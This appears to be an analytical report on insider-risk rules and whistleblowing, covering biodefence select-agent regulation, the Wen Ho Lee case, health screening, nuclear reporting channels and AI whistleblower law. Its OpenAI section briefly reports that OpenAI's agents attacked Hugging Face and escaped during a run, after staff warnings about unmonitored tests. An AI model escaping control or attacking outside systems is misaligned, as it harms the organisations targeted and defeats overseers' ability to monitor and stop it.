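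The fall in papers per dollar is a poor measure of the effect of the rules alone. After the anthrax letters, NIH spending on biodefence grew from tens of millions of dollars a year to over $1.5 billion, and some of it paid for new laboratories that would not produce papers for years. If a field publishes 17 papers on $1 million, and its funding then rises tenfold while its output triples, it will publish about 5 papers per $1 million even if no rule has changed. Comparison with *Klebsiella* does not correct for this, because the biodefence money did not target it. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* also points out that government agencies added stricter rules of their own, so the two laws were not the only new burden.

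Scientists reported that the rules discouraged people from working with select agents. In July 2009 the virologist Peter Palese said many of his students did not want to get involved with them, according to Dance, in *Biosecurity rules under review*. Robert Richardson, then Cornell University's vice provost for research, said the number of people there who could work on select agents had fallen from 38 to 2. These are individual accounts, and newcomers more than replaced the people who left the anthrax and Ebola fields, so the loss may have been more in experience than in numbers.

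Some rules also made their exemptions hard to get. A weakened strain might not need full security, but a scientist first had to prove that it was harmless. James Roth, a veterinary microbiologist and NSABB member, told Dance that researchers would need select-agent clearance to gather that proof.

Other laboratories destroyed their collections. In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed more than 100 vials of anthrax, some over 70 years old, to avoid the trouble of guarding them. Fear and the expected cost of security led it to do this before Congress had passed the first of the new laws. The vials might have helped investigators compare strains. *Pathogen Security* cites the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who worried more broadly that rules meant to prevent an attack could hold back work on vaccines and treatments and leave society more vulnerable.

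### The investigation of Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 American intelligence analysts concluded that China had obtained secret information about the W88, a US nuclear warhead. By 1996 an Energy Department inquiry into the source had identified Wen Ho Lee and his wife as the leading suspects. Lee was a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons codes at the Los Alamos laboratory. The FBI then opened a full investigation, which went wrong in several ways.

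1. The Energy Department's inquiry concentrated on Los Alamos, although many other government offices and contractors held information about the warhead.
2. The FBI largely accepted the department's conclusion instead of looking for other possible sources.
3. Investigators did not search Lee's work computer for years, although he had signed a form that allowed monitoring.
4. In 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it did not need to leave Lee in his post for the sake of the investigation. Lee kept his access for more than a year afterwards.

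The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, soon after newspapers reported the suspicions. Investigators then found that he had copied a large amount of weapons code to an unsecured computer network and portable tapes, which was a serious breach but not the crime they had been investigating. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of them for passing anything to China. He spent about nine months in solitary confinement, and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony against him.

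In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other charges. The judge, James Parker, apologised to him for how the government had detained him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks to the press. Nobody has been convicted of giving China the W88 information.

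People disagreed about whether Lee's ethnicity had made him a suspect. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said it was a major factor. The official who had led the Energy Department's effort denied this. An internal Justice Department review strongly criticised the inquiry but did not conclude that officials had chosen Lee because of his race.

The investigation was unfair to Lee and bad for security. An automatic alert for large transfers of weapons code would have flagged what he actually did, regardless of his background, and could have done so years earlier.

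#### Nationality as a warning sign

Foreign governments do recruit among their own citizens and emigrants, but a company that watches only those staff more closely can miss much of the risk. Suppose 300 of a company's 2,000 employees come from one country, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, ten times the chance for everyone else. Investigating all 300 would find a spy only about a quarter of the time. The other 1,700 employees, whom the company would not be investigating, would account for about 36 per cent of the expected spies.

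Suspicion also drives away people the company needs. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against many academics. The department ended the programme in 2022, partly because it was seen as unfair to people with ties to China. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities by Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were volunteers, so the survey may overstate how common these fears were.

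American law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. It is fairer to ask everyone in a sensitive post about foreign payments, outside jobs and pressure from a government, and to investigate particular acts. The camera footage and recordings in Abdulrahman Alfozan's case are evidence about particular acts, but his Saudi nationality is very little evidence of whether he did what prosecutors allege.

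### Staff who hide an illness

Health questions in reliability programmes can backfire, because staff who expect to lose their jobs for seeing a doctor may avoid doing so. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56 per cent said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their medical certificate. About 27 per cent had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The pilots were not a random sample, but their incentives resemble those of laboratory staff in a strict programme.

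In an extreme case, the co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 had hidden from the airline that doctors had declared him unfit for work. He had reason to fear losing his licence and income, and German confidentiality rules discouraged his doctors from informing his employer.

At public meetings in 2009, many biologists were unsure how the FBI check dealt with mental health and sexual orientation, and the National Research Council thought this was adding to their anxiety. The check ignores voluntary mental health treatment, but a scientist who did not know this might avoid getting help. The lifelong ban on people who have been committed to a mental institution applies even after successful treatment, which the council said went against much current medical thinking.

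Employers can reduce the incentive to hide an illness. A doctor who works separately from management can tell the employer whether someone is fit, temporarily unfit or fit for certain tasks, without giving the diagnosis. The employer can also keep paying staff who report a problem, give them other work for a time and set out clearly how they can return to their usual job. This would cost some money, but medical questions are of little use if most people answer them falsely.

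Experts in personnel screening have long worried that intrusive checks could create the kind of resentful employee they are meant to detect. The National Research Council found no clear evidence that screening changes how people later behave, but advised officials to consider how researchers would see it.

### The case for strict rules

These drawbacks have to be weighed against irreversible harms. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, told Dance that the country needed to "sharply reduce" the number of people and institutions with access to select agents. About 12,000 people at some 400 facilities then had clearance. In June 2009 the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had announced finding 9,220 samples that were not listed in its records, some of them decades old. Shrinking the field may be worth the loss of some papers if it leaves far fewer people with access to anthrax, particularly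 if those papers would have contributed little to vaccines or treatments.

Strict rules can also protect staff. A door record can show that an innocent person was elsewhere, and a two-person rule gives a careful scientist a witness. Clear limits on access reduce the number of people investigators have to question after a loss.

Employees sometimes want stricter rules than their managers do. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI staff who complained about security argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Several former employees were not surprised when the company announced that it had found a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

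### Why people with access need a way to report

Staff whose access would let them misuse a model or a pathogen are often the first to notice that something is wrong. An evaluator might see that nobody is monitoring a test, or a technician might see a colleague enter the wrong room. Managers and regulators may learn of such problems only if somebody tells them. Staff also need a way to report concerns outside the organisation when their managers caused the problem or have decided to accept it.

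Suppose five people notice a danger and each has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 99 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 41 per cent. One well-publicised dismissal can frighten all five, so punishing one person unfairly can do more damage than it seems.

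#### Reporting in nuclear plants and laboratories

American nuclear workers can take a safety concern to their managers, to the plant's employee-concerns programme or directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC tries to protect their identity and can penalise a plant that retaliates. Workers who suffer retaliation also have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay.

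The routes for raising concerns do not always work. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer for the operator of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, realised that staff were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the plant's safety analysis allowed. After a long dispute with his managers, he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose own staff had known about the practice for years. The case became national news in 1996. The NRC then required the company to fix its safety problems before restarting the reactors, and to pay an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns.

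Laboratories that hold select agents must tell approved staff how to contact government hotlines that take anonymous reports of safety and security concerns. These hotlines help staff who want to report a colleague or manager, but are less useful to scientists who need to report their own mistakes.

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew it. A jury cleared him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, most of them over money from research contracts and a few over a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison. Prosecutors could reasonably pursue real offences, but other scientists could also conclude that reporting a missing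 vial might lead to an investigation of their whole career.

### What the law protects at AI companies

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI staff are not yet illegal.

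California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected staff who have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger does not have to be illegal.

- **Who is protected.** The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
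- **Whom they can tell.** They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.
- **Internal reports.** A large developer must offer an anonymous channel and update the person who used it every month. It must normally share the reports with its officers and directors every three months.
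- **Retaliation.** If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the act covers. An engineer who maintains servers or a contractor who rates a model's answers might see an unmonitored test but not be covered. The rule on retaliation is still valuable because employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for complaining.

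New York's frontier-AI law has no comparable section, but the state's general labour law protects employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. US federal proposals were still before Congress in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

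These laws protect the person who gives a warning, and some require the company to investigate or reply, but none requires the company to follow the advice in the warning.

### Two disputes at OpenAI

#### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that examined it.

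The three replied in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and on social media.

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was part of his job. He says he tried to follow the company's policies, which were still developing during the investigation.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on keeping models possible to monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
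- **Wang** says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it did not do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each fired employee had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping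 outside evaluators and setting clear rules for working with them.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he should not have. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company has not disclosed its specific reasons. Employers often keep such details private, and publishing them might reveal more confidential information. Neither point explains why OpenAI would withhold written reasons from the dismissed staff themselves, as Korbak says it did in his case. The Energy Department's reliability programme requires written reasons.

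Wang's account, if accurate, also describes a failure of access control. Permission to read the executive's email should have ended when the recruiting work did, without her having to ask.

#### The warnings before the July attack

The second dispute concerns two employees who warned top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails that Times reporters had seen. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

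*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it had to improve faster.

The executives replied to the emails. They seem to have understood the concern but put the schedule first. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack, and in the September escape, staff were slow to stop the run even though OpenAI's monitoring caught it quickly. But the employees had warned of a weakness that mattered later. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped (Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable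 Relief*). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Independent security researchers described similar trouble to the New York Times, saying that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed employees' internal messages.

### Telling a leak from a warning

The two employees who sent the emails also spoke to the New York Times without permission, so their case involves both an internal warning and what the company could call a leak. The table shows how six possible rules would apply to both disputes.

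| Rule | The three dismissals | The ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing anything confidential without permission is a leak | Depends on what OpenAI had allowed, which is in dispute | Allows the emails but forbids going to anyone outside, even after a refusal |
| Only reports of broken laws are legitimate | Gives little protection, since the researchers' contacts were mostly ordinary safety work | Gives little protection, since poor monitoring of a test may be legal |
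| Anyone acting in good faith is protected | Protects all three if their accounts are true, but motives are hard to check | Protects the emails and the interviews, but would also protect a sincere person who published dangerous details |
| Only listed recipients are allowed | Allows contact with METR, but doesn't settle which documents it could see | Allows the emails and a report to a regulator, but not the interviews |
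| People may share only what the recipient needs to judge the danger | Helps Balesni if he removed the sensitive details, as he says | Allows a description of the missing monitoring, without code or model weights |
| Staff go to managers first, then a regulator, then the public | Has little bearing on contacts that were part of the job | Lets the employees go to a regulator once the executives refuse |

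A combination of the last three rules would handle both disputes better than any single rule. A company would list the people and organisations staff can report to, always including a regulator, and state what each outside evaluator may see. Staff would share no more than the recipient needed. They could go to the regulator if managers did not deal with a serious warning within a fixed time, or at once if the danger was imminent or they expected managers to hide evidence.

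The hardest rule to set is when staff may go public. The European directive generally protects people who do so if an outside authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects them if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Under that rule, the two OpenAI employees would normally have had to try an authority before the newspaper. A company can develop a new AI model in four months, so a limit shorter than three months may suit AI better.

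Limiting what whistleblowers may disclose is the best protection against a malicious insider who claims to be one. Staff can show that a company is careless with model weights or the recipe for a pathogen without sending either to a journalist. A regulator who needs to see such material can inspect it on the company's premises.

These rules would have helped less with the three dismissals, because the dispute is largely about facts. Someone would have to compare the documents the researchers shared with the permissions they had at the time. OpenAI could let a reviewer accepted by both sides do this in confidence and publish only whether the evidence supported the dismissals. Companies could routinely hold such a review when they dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an outside auditor.
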